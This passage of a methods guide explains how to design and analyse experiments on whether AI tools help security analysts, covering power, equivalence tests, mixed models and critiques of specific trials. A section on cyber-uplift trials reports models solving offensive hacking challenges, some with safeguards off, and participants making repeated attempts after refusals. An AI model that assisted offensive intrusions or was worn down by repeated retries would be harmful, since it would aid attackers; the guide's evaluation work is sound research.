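Practitioners liked tools that explained obscure logs in plain language or removed obvious false alarms. One reported that the average time to sort an alert fell from about 45 minutes to less than two. Another said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. A third used a model to write firewall rules and, after checking and correcting them, wasn't sure whether it had saved any time.

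The counts don't show how often the tools work or fail. The posts are anonymous, so nobody can verify the writers' jobs, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than most analysts. METR's results also give reason to doubt individual claims about time saved. The posts are most useful as a source of questions, for example about the effort of checking answers or the fear of leaking confidential data. That fear hardly arises in an experiment with invented cases, so a tool that participants rate highly there may still go unused at work.

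### Writing the questions and choosing when to ask

| Badly formed question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Did the AI improve your decisions?" | Participants don't know the right answers | "Did the AI's reply change your answer to this case?" |
| "How much time did the AI save you?" | It assumes a saving, and asks about work that never took place | "How many minutes did you spend on this case?" |
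| "Was the AI clear and trustworthy?" | It asks two things at once | One question about each |
| "How likely are you to use AI in future?" | It doesn't specify the tool or the task | "For how many of your next ten alerts would you open this tool?" |

A question can also cover only half the task. Mbaka and Tuma planned to ask how useful each aid was for correctly identifying realistic threats. A student could truthfully answer "very useful" about a chatbot that helped them identify the real threats but led them to accept most of the fabricated ones. Researchers could fix this by asking separately about recognising real threats and rejecting false ones.

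The control group never used the AI, so its members can't answer questions about it, which leaves the AI group's answers without a comparison. Questions about effort, time and confidence are more valuable because both groups can answer them and random assignment makes the answers comparable.

Each question also has a natural moment:

- After each case, ask for confidence and perhaps effort. Researchers can match these answers to the ground truth, but every extra question takes time and may make people think harder about the AI than they would at work. Two questions that take 15 seconds in total add five minutes to a study of 20 cases.
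- After each scenario, ask how useful the AI was. Mbaka and Tuma did this in their pilot, where more students found ChatGPT useful for Kubernetes than for GitHub. A single question at the end would have hidden the difference.
- At the end, ask whether people would use the tool again and what annoyed them. They should answer before the debriefing, because learning that some advice was deliberately wrong could change their opinion of all of it.

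### Showing that two ratings are about equal

To show that people found two aids equally useful, researchers can use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the ratings differ by at least some margin and checks whether the data rule that out. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a large difference.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.5 points, one test checks whether the true difference is above −0.5 and the other whether it is below +0.5. Both must be significant, normally at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.5 and +0.5.

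Suppose participants rate fixed advice at 3.7 out of 5 and free chat at 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

| | 15 people per group | 40 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ratings | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary test for a difference | p = 0.79 | p = 0.66 |
| Test that the difference is above −0.5 | p = 0.06 | p < 0.01 |
| Test that the difference is below +0.5 | p = 0.14 | p = 0.04 |
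| 90% interval | −0.52 to 0.72 | −0.27 to 0.47 |
| Equivalent within 0.5 points? | Not shown | Yes |

Neither study finds a significant difference, but only the larger one shows that any difference is smaller than half a point. Two ratings can also be both significantly different and equivalent. With 400 people per group, a difference of 0.2 would be clearly distinguishable from zero but well within the half-point margin.

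The margin should be the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision. If half the participants moved up one step on the scale, the average would rise by half a point. Researchers can ask the people who will choose between the tools how large a gap would matter to them, and write the figure into the plan before collecting data. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick one wide enough to show equivalence. A margin of a full point is usually too wide, because many tools get average ratings between 3 and 4 and would all count as equivalent.

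Mbaka and Tuma plan to set their margin in advance and use two one-sided Mann–Whitney tests, which compare the rank order of ratings instead of their averages. The method shifts one group's ratings by the margin before ranking them. On a five-point scale, any margin between zero and one gives the same result. For example, a 4 lowered to 3.9 or to 3.1 has the same rank, because it is still below every 4 and above every 3 in the other group. A margin of 0.1 is therefore no stricter than a margin of 0.9. Comparing average ratings avoids this problem.

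The Mann–Whitney test also assumes that the two sets of ratings come from different people. But one of Mbaka and Tuma's hypotheses concerns participants who have both the diagram and ChatGPT and rate each, so the same people give both sets of ratings. For that comparison, researchers should calculate the difference between each person's two ratings and test whether the average difference lies within the margin.

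## Sample size and statistical analysis

A study needs enough people and enough cases to detect the smallest benefit that would change somebody's decision. Researchers should work out both numbers before recruiting, because adding participants after seeing the results can bias the findings.

### How many people

Suppose a security team would adopt a chatbot if it raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The researchers want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gain is 5 points. With separate groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is:

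n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 ÷ 5)² ≈ 91

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study needs about 182 people in total. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many.

In a crossover, the calculation also uses r, the correlation between people's scores with and without the AI:

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 ÷ 5)²

If r is 0.5, the study needs about 46 people in all, a quarter of 182, but each person judges twice as many cases. Accuracy of around 70%, a standard deviation of 12 points and an r of 0.5 imply about 28 cases per score, so each person in the crossover judges 56. If they judged only 14 cases with the AI and 14 without, their scores would be noisier, and the study would need about 91 people in all.

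Few security studies are this large. Bono had 56 analysts in the AI group and 52 in the control group, enough to detect a difference of about 6.5 points if scores varied as they do in this example. *Insights Generator* (2026) tested a tool for diagnosing faults in AI agents with six experts per group, and calculates that a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which would be 22 points in this example. The experts with the tool scored 14 points higher, and the paper checked this result with a method suited to tiny samples. Of the 924 ways to split 12 people into two groups of six, only 12 give a difference at least that large, so p is 12 ÷ 924, or 0.013.

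Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 20 people per group, a true gain of 5 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, when chance had inflated the estimate to roughly 7.5 points or more. If journals publish only the significant results, the published benefit will be at least one and a half times the real one.

### How many cases

More cases make each person's score less noisy, but they don't remove real differences in skill between people. In the example, noise and skill differences contribute equally to the variation in scores at 28 cases per person.

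| Cases per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 14 | 137 |
| 28 | 91 |
| 56 | 68 |
| 112 | 57 |
| No limit | 46 |

Giving each participant 28 cases instead of 14 reduces the required sample by 46 people per group, while going from 56 to 112 reduces it by only 11 and would exhaust the participants. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* found the same pattern in research on how people combine what they see and hear. To detect a 10% difference between populations, a study needed 450 people if it used one stimulus, 300 if it used two and 205 if it used 16.

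The table's figures apply only to the particular cases in each study. Researchers usually want to know about threats of this kind in general, and the AI will help with some and mislead people about others. Suppose its effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points. The study with 91 people per group and 28 cases would have only about 32% power to detect an average gain of 5 points across all such threats. Even with unlimited people, 28 cases would give only 42% power, and reaching 80% would take at least 71 cases.

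No participant has to judge all 71. Researchers can write 100 threats and give each person a random 28 of them, half real and half fabricated. The answer key takes longer to prepare, but participants spend no extra time. Laboratory psychologists can sometimes recruit fewer people and test each one more times. *Power Contours* examines this trade-off, but most of its data sets come from experiments that repeat identical stimuli, and an analyst can't judge the same threat 50 times.

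### Simulating the study first

These formulas become unreliable when people and cases both vary, some participants drop out and the outcome is yes or no. A simulation handles all of this:

1. Write down the assumed hit and false-alarm rates, the effect of the AI, and how much people and cases differ.
2. Have a computer generate answers for an invented study with those properties.
3. Run the planned analysis on the invented answers.
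4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the result is significant. That share is the power.
5. Change the numbers of people and cases until the power is high enough, then try less favourable assumptions.

Simulating power can prevent a serious underestimate of the sample size needed. For *Internet-based language production research with overt articulation*, a simple calculation suggested that 36 participants would give 80% power. A later simulation that allowed the effect to vary between test items estimated power at 72% for one task and 60% for the other, even with 96 participants.

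Simulating a study with no true effect is just as useful, because the analysis should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. If it does so 15% of the time, the analysis is wrong.

### One model for hits and false alarms

A single statistical model can estimate how the AI changes both people's ability to tell real threats from fabricated ones and their leaning towards "real". In words, the probability that someone says "real" depends on whether they have the AI, whether the threat is real, the combination of the two, who the person is and which case it is. In symbols:

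P(says "real") = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × Real + b₃ × AI × Real + person + case)

Φ reverses the function z used earlier, turning a position on the bell curve back into a probability. Statisticians call this a probit link. AI is 1 for someone with the AI and 0 for someone without it. Real is +½ for a real threat and −½ for a fabricated one.

In the model, for a typical person and case without the AI, z(hit rate) is b₀ + ½b₂ and z(false-alarm rate) is b₀ − ½b₂. The difference between them is d′, which equals b₂. With the AI, d′ is b₂ + b₃, so the interaction, b₃, is the change in d′ that the AI causes. The criterion c is −b₀ without the AI and −(b₀ + b₁) with it, so a positive b₁ means that the AI makes people more willing to say "real".

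The averages from Mbaka and Tuma's pilot show how to read the result, using the students with only ChatGPT and those with no aid.

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0.07 | Almost no leaning without ChatGPT |
| b₁ | 0.67 | A strong shift towards "real" with ChatGPT |
| b₂ | 1.14 | d′ without ChatGPT |
| b₃ | 0.49 | Increase in d′ with ChatGPT |

With these values, the formula for a real threat judged with ChatGPT gives Φ(1.55), or 94%, which matches the students' hit rate. Some papers code fabricated threats as 0 and real ones as 1. The interaction still gives the change in d′, but b₀ describes only the fabricated threats, so readers need to check the coding before interpreting b₀. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information* uses the same 0/1 coding to study when people expect antibiotics.

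The person and case terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats the participants and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. A model that combines random effects with ordinary effects such as b₁ is a mixed-effects model. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends such models for studies of lie detection, where researchers have long averaged each person's right answers, which mixes up skill with a leaning towards "lie" or "truth". *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) provides working code in the statistics language R. A security researcher could adapt this code by replacing lies with real threats.

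Security researchers already use similar models. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) models whether people judged emails correctly, with random effects for participants and emails. Each additional phishing-like feature in a legitimate email cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 32%. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) modelled errors in rating vulnerabilities in the same way, and found that security knowledge explained only a small part of the variation.

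The formula above still assumes that the AI helps equally on every case. The main analysis should normally let the AI's effect vary between cases and d′ vary between people. A small data set may not support all these terms, so the plan should specify which to drop first.

### Treating every answer as independent

If 40 people each judge 20 threats, the study collects 800 answers, but these contain less information than answers from 800 different people. For example, someone who misunderstands access rights will get several threats wrong for the same reason.

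Take the earlier example in which people's accuracy varied around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 5% of the variance in single answers then comes from differences between people, and the 800 answers are worth roughly:

800 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.048] ≈ 420

An analysis that ignores this puts the standard error of the AI's effect at 3.2 points instead of 4.5. If the AI has no effect, it will find a significant one about 16% of the time. This rises to about 26% if the AI's effect also varies between cases by 15 points and the researchers draw conclusions about threats in general.

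In a crossover, treating one person's attempts as if they came from different people can hide a real effect, because it discards the comparison between that person's results with and without AI. Biolo and colleagues plan to use Fisher's exact test to compare the share of fake fixes, but the test assumes that every attempt comes from a different person. Each of their participants will make two attempts with AI and two without, so a mixed-effects model would suit their design better.

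### Comparing ordered amounts of help

After the pilot, Mbaka and Tuma decided to drop the group with only the diagram. The main study would compare no aid, ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with the diagram, using Helmert contrasts, which compare each level of an ordered series with the average of the levels after it. Statisticians have used them to find the smallest effective dose of a drug.

The table gives the weight of each group in the two comparisons, and the result each would have produced for accuracy in the pilot.

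| Comparison | No aid | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and diagram | Pilot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any aid against none | −1 | +½ | +½ | −8 points |
| Adding the diagram to ChatGPT | 0 | −1 | +1 | −20 points |

Making two planned comparisons instead of three pairwise ones leaves fewer chances for a false positive. But averaging the groups that had aid can mislead. Students with only ChatGPT were 2 points more accurate than those with no aid, yet the difference between any aid and none is −8 points because students with both aids did badly.

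Helmert contrasts make sense when each level is more of the same thing, as with doses, but a diagram is a different kind of aid from ChatGPT. With the diagram-only group gone, the study also can't show what ChatGPT adds for analysts who already have a diagram, as many do in their work. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether ChatGPT helps should name the direct comparison between ChatGPT and no aid as the main test.

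### Several outcomes

A single primary outcome needs no correction for multiple testing. For secondary outcomes, many researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as Basque and colleagues did and Biolo and colleagues plan to do. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With five outcomes, the limits are one fifth of 5%, two fifths of 5% and so on, up to 5%. The researcher finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it in the list as significant.

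| Outcome | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Confidence | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Quality of reasons | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Effort | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Wish to use the tool again | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

The stricter Bonferroni correction accepts a result only if its p-value is below 0.01, so only the result for time would pass. The plan should state which correction will be used and list every outcome, because leaving out a disappointing outcome makes it easier for the others to pass.

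### When time runs out

If a study has a time limit, researchers can't see how long the slowest participants would have taken. Suppose five people work with AI and five without, and everyone must stop after 30 minutes.

| | Without AI | With AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes each person would need | 10, 20, 28, 40, 60 | 8, 16, 24, 29, 45 | |
| True average | 31.6 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| Average, counting unfinished work as 30 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
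| Average of those who finished | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0 |

The measured time saving disappears if unfinished work is excluded, because the AI enabled a slower person to finish and that person's 29 minutes raised the average time with AI.

Medical researchers developed survival analysis to handle patients who are still alive when a study ends. Here, it can use the fact that someone needed more than 30 minutes to finish without guessing how many more. Biolo and colleagues plan to use its most common form, the Cox model, with a random effect for each person. At each moment, the model compares the finishing rates of people still working with and without AI. A hazard ratio of 1.5 would mean that the rate is 50% higher with AI.

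The plan measures each participant's time to their last submission that runs, whether or not it repairs the flaw, so someone who submits a useless patch after five minutes counts as fast. To measure what a security team cares about, the analysis could time participants to their first secure repair and treat anyone without one as unfinished at 30 minutes.

### People who never use the AI

The main analysis keeps people in their assigned group even if they never use the AI. If only 70% of an AI group use the chatbot, the other 30% are still analysed as part of that group.

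| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control group | 70% |
| AI group: people who used the chatbot | 78% |
| AI group: people who didn't | 66% |
| AI group: everyone | 74.4% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average, including participants who didn't use it. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs this figure, because some employees won't use the tool either. Comparing only the users with the control group gives 8 points, which overstates the effect because the people who chose to use the chatbot were already more accurate.

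Dividing 4.4 points by the 70% who used the chatbot gives about 6.3 points, an estimate of the benefit to those users. This estimate is valid if being offered a chatbot made no difference to people who didn't use it, and if nobody in the control group used one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports results separately for everyone in the analysis and for those who followed the protocol, so readers can see whether the choice of group affects the results.

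Staff can also make mistakes when giving participants the tools. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 people used two tools in turn, and a recording showed that one of them had used the tools in the wrong order. The researchers relabelled that person's answers to match the tool actually used, checked all the other sessions by the same rule and disclosed the change. Relabelling was sensible because this participant had used both tools and the question was how people did with each. Reporting the result under the original labels as well would have shown whether the change affected it.

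### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials of AI help in cybersecurity. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants. The participants attempted practice attacks instead of judging threats, but the statistical problems are the same.

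Half the participants had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half did not. The results distinguish novices from technical participants. The challenges formed three chains, each covering a complete operation in stages, and the main outcome was whether a participant finished a chain.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion with AI, easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
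| Speed with AI among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping with basic skills and motivation to continue. Half the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts.

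An 18-point gain for novices would matter a great deal, and the trial doesn't rule it out. If each skill tier had about 39 people with AI and 39 without, and about 40% finished the easiest chain, the 95% interval for the novices' gain would run from about −4 to 40 points. With tiers of that size, the trial could reliably detect only gains of about 31 points or more.

The trial also does not establish that novices gained more than technical participants. Under the same assumptions, the 13-point gap between their gains has an interval from about −18 to 44. The speed figures cover only people who finished, so if AI enabled some slower people to finish, the comparison would understate how much it sped people up.

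The harder chains show that chatbot access was not enough for people to finish them. If two of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true completion rate would very probably be below 9%. These chains can't show whether AI helps a little, because when nobody can do a task, the groups can't differ.

That conclusion applies to chatbots from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that runs Claude models as agents. Models available by April 2026 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the trial had eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program could now do the same. This is plausible, since their prompts needed no security knowledge, but researchers rather than novices operated the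 agent.

Models have continued to improve since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

#### Reporting a result that isn't significant

Researchers should report an interval estimate with any non-significant result, so that readers can see which effects remain possible. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether chatbots change people's values, also gives the smallest effect it could have detected with 80% power beside every such result. Researchers who want to claim that the AI makes no practical difference need an equivalence test. Without one, a finding of "no evidence of uplift" may be uninformative. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation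 in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial that reported this finding with eight participants.

Chat records can help explain a disappointing result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread conversations from a 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Both this advice and the novices' lack of practical experience were therefore obstacles, and a more accurate model might produce a different result.

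### Registering the plan

To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan should fix the primary outcome, the sample size, the statistical model, and the rules for handling unfinished cases and excluding participants. Researchers may still depart from the plan or explore the data further, as long as they say so.

Researchers also need to specify in the plan when recruitment will stop. If they test the results after each fifth of the participants and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive when the AI has no effect. They can use methods that set stricter thresholds for interim tests, but they have to choose the method in advance.

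In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the main study, when the design can still be corrected, and a journal usually promises to publish the results even if they show no benefit. But a reviewed plan can still be incomplete. Mbaka and Tuma's report specifies the contrasts and the equivalence test but sets no target number of practitioners. Biolo and colleagues aim for 60 people to detect a "medium" effect but don't say how large that is in minutes or secure repairs.

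A sample-size target also controls only chance error. *Less is More* (2022), a code-review experiment unrelated to Mbaka's study of the same name, needed at least 143 participants and got 150. It takes this as a sign that its sample was representative, but a large sample can still differ from the population being studied.

### A stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, which draw on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The most demanding is that a new claim about AI's effects should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This threshold comes from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

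The argument for a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 is that early studies set expectations for a whole field. Suppose researchers run 100 studies with 80% power, and the AI really helps in 20 of them. With a threshold of 0.05, they will find 16 of the 20 real benefits and about four false ones, so a fifth of the reported benefits will be false. With a threshold of 0.005 and samples large enough to keep the same power, the false share falls to about 2%.

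| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, people per group | 91 | 154 |
| Crossover, people in all | 46 | 77 |
| Power with 91 people per group | 80% | 50% |

The stricter threshold therefore requires about 70% more people. The guidelines also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect is unknown, which means between 167 and 296 people in each group. Bono's whole trial had 167 people. With very small samples, some common tests can't reach the threshold. For example, the lowest p-value a Mann–Whitney test can give with five people per group is 0.008.

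In Bono's trial, the increase in missed attacks after false reassurance would meet the significance threshold (p = 0.001), but the reduction in false alarms would not (p = 0.009). The faster progress of novices in Basque and colleagues' study would not meet it either (p = 0.03). The guidelines recommend that researchers describe such evidence as suggestive rather than dismiss it, and report the effect size with its interval.

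*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small for significant results, argues that future studies should focus more on how AI helps people and less on statistical significance. That is good advice for a pilot, where watching ten people may reveal a badly designed task, but a security team can't learn from a study that small whether the tool works.

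The 0.005 threshold is reasonable for a public claim that a tool improves analysts' judgement, but it is too strict for evidence of harm. If a study finds, with a p-value of 0.02, that a chatbot leads analysts to miss more attacks, a security team should investigate before relying on the chatbot. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies.

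### What a paper must disclose

- Where and when the researchers registered the plan, and every departure from it.
- How they chose the sample size, including the assumed effect and variation.
- How many people they invited, assigned to each group, excluded and analysed.
- How many cases were real and how many harmless, and which ones each person saw.
- The primary result by assigned group, in its original units, with a 95% interval and the exact p-value.
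- The share of each group that used AI, including undeclared use.
- Every secondary outcome, including the disappointing ones.
- The full statistical model, with its random effects and the treatment of missing or unfinished cases.
- The analysis code and anonymised data, with one row for each person's answer to each case.
- Who paid for the study, who supplied the AI, and whether either could influence the design or publication.

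## Studies inside working security teams

Even if an experiment shows that analysts judge prepared cases better with an AI, researchers have to study real work to find out whether the AI still helps on a night shift six months later, when it is no longer new. In real work, researchers lose most of their control over the conditions.

The most serious problem with studying a working team is the lack of known correct answers to score analysts against. If an analyst closes an alert as harmless and it was an attack, the team may learn this weeks later or never. Real cases also arrive only once, so one analyst may get easier alerts than another. Analysts choose when to consult the AI, and may use it only for the hardest alerts or the dullest ones. Its output can also reach colleagues who never use the tool, because an AI-written note in a ticket (the record of an alert and what the team did about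 it) is visible to whoever opens the ticket next.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated investigations | Whether people do better with the tool on set cases | Real workload and consequences |
| Usage records | What analysts ask, and how often | A comparison with work without the AI |
| Before-and-after records | Whether results changed when a team adopted the AI | Proof that the AI caused the change |
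| Observation on the job | Why analysts use or ignore the tool | Large numbers, and distance from the people under study |

### Simulated investigations with Dropzone's product

In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of security operations to two groups. One group used an AI product made by Dropzone AI, and the other used two conventional tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

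The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that people with the AI finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster, and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Random assignment is a strength of the study, and with about 74 people in each group, time savings this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The accuracy figures are much harder to interpret. The maker's page about the study, Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, describes the 22–29% as accuracy in identifying required actions. A blog post by Dropzone AI describes the same figures as the likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives another set of scores:

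| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage alert | 97% | 86% | 11 points |
| Failed logins | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

These scores can't be the ones behind the headline figure, because a score 22% higher than 86% would be 105%. The headline figure probably measures whether people chose the right follow-up steps, which is useful but different from deciding whether an attack is real. If the scores in the table are the shares of people who judged each alert correctly, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −8 to 16 points.

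Both alerts also appear to describe real attacks. If so, someone who called every alert an attack would have been right both times, and the study couldn't measure false alarms.

The Alliance scored answers against "ideal responses" modelled by experts. This is fair if the markers didn't know which tool each person had used and the experts hadn't seen the product's reports. Otherwise, text copied from the AI could earn marks just for resembling the ideal response.

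Completeness scores fell by 29% between the first alert and the second among analysts without the AI, and by 16% among those with it. The Alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue. But unless half of each group did the alerts in the reverse order, the difference may have arisen because the conventional tools were less suited to the second alert.

Dropzone supported the project and is a corporate member of the Alliance. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states in its press release that Dropzone had no influence on the content and that the Alliance's own staff analysed the data. Dropzone claims in its advertising that "94% of skeptical SOC analysts became AI advocates", although its blog post gives participants' attitude to AI before the study as 8.6 out of 10.

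### Ten months of questions to GPT-4

The security company eSentire monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. It let analysts who volunteered use GPT-4. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 3,090 usable queries that 45 of them sent between May 2023 and March 2024. Several of the researchers work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, for example what a command found in a computer's logs would do. They asked for help with writing in another 22% and about code in 11%. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day to more than 30, but it varied widely between analysts. One person sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only a little.

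Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and advise designers to leave verdicts out by default in investigations. The data don't fully support this. The company banned analysts from entering confidential information and GPT-4 had no access to company systems, so the model often lacked the facts needed for a verdict. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so they could get something close to a verdict without requesting one.

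Interviews support the conclusion somewhat better. Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central concern.

The eSentire records can't show whether GPT-4 improved anyone's decisions, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They had no comparison group and no data on accuracy or speed, and they systematically classified the questions but not the replies. The records also don't make clear why people stopped using the model. Thirteen analysts used it for only a month or two. One stopped right after GPT-4 refused a request and another after two wrong answers in a row, but nine showed no sign of frustration. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, the next phase will cover two years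 and include analysts' own accounts, which may explain why some of them stopped.

Usage records are most useful for choosing what to test. An experiment in which a chatbot gives verdicts on threats covers a small part of what these analysts asked for. Asking people to work out what an unfamiliar command does, with and without a model, would be closer to how these analysts use chatbots each day.

### Microsoft's records from live operations

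Microsoft has used operational records to look for improvements associated with adopting generative AI. Its first analysis linked adoption to a 30% shorter average time to resolve a security incident (a group of related alerts). *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) linked adoption to statistically significant improvements in four more measures: the number of alerts per incident, the probability that a team reopens a closed incident, the time to classify an alert about data leaving the organisation, and the time to resolve conflicting device policies.

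Reopened incidents come closest to measuring judgement, since a team may reopen an incident when it discovers that the closure was a mistake. But a team that discovers fewer of its mistakes may also reopen fewer incidents, which can make its judgement look better than it is.

Suppose a team wrongly closes 20 attacks and later discovers 10 of them. With an AI that writes convincing explanations, it wrongly closes 25 and later discovers 5. The number of reopened cases halves, even though the team misses more attacks.

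Organisations that choose to adopt an AI tool may differ from those that don't. A difference-in-differences comparison is a common way to reduce this problem. If the average time to resolve an incident falls from ten hours to six among adopters, and from ten to eight elsewhere over the same months, the AI's estimated effect is a reduction of two hours instead of four. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a quiet summer, but not the effect of a new manager who reorganised the team and bought the AI in the same month. A team that buys a tool after an unusually bad quarter would also probably have improved without it.

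Bono and colleagues describe their results as robust, and the earlier estimate also held up under several modelling choices. Such checks can show that a result doesn't depend on one statistical decision, but they can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Bono and colleagues accept that their data can't establish cause, but Microsoft omits this caution in a marketing sheet, where it says that its Copilot "reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23%". Bono's randomised phishing trial provides much stronger evidence about judgement, even though its analysts worked through a prepared queue.

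### What two researchers learned by working as analysts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as junior analysts in a university's security operations centre. They built an AI agent that gathered the evidence on an alert and drafted the closing report. Managers picked six other analysts for their experience, and these analysts used the agent on real alerts during the last four months. The researchers then compared the agent's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets.

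Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67%. They often filed its evidence almost unchanged but deleted the action it recommended. A study that measured reliance by copied text would therefore have exaggerated the agent's influence on decisions.

In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three tickets. The students knew that the facts in its drafts were right, but that analysts wouldn't accept them as plain text. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. A researcher who had only the logs might have guessed that the drafts were inaccurate. Analysts always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the students had the agent attach a screenshot of each source it consulted. After that change, analysts used it on another 105 tickets, and in the last four weeks they used it for nearly half of all tickets.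 Growing familiarity and a later change to the report's layout may also have contributed to the increase.

Working there also helped the students understand why analysts overruled the agent. The agent rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those were the same type of alert, triggered by a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but students also use it for their own projects, and the analysts knew how common that was on campus. Still, nobody investigated these alerts independently, so one or two could have been attacks. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some tickets.

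The students risked bias by building the agent, helping colleagues use it and then assessing it themselves. Those colleagues may have been reluctant to criticise it. Three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% relies on analysts' own estimates, including how long a ticket takes by hand, and METR's study of programmers showed how unreliable such estimates can be. An observer who had no part in building the tool could collect the same field notes with less risk of bias.

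### A workable field design

Banstola and colleagues considered controlled experiments infeasible in their centre, where a handful of people used the agent. A larger organisation can run one, for example a company with eight teams of five analysts and 20 weeks to spare.

#### Introduce the tool in random order

The researchers draw lots to decide when each team gets the AI. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design.

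| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two teams | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Next two | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Next two | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Last two | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

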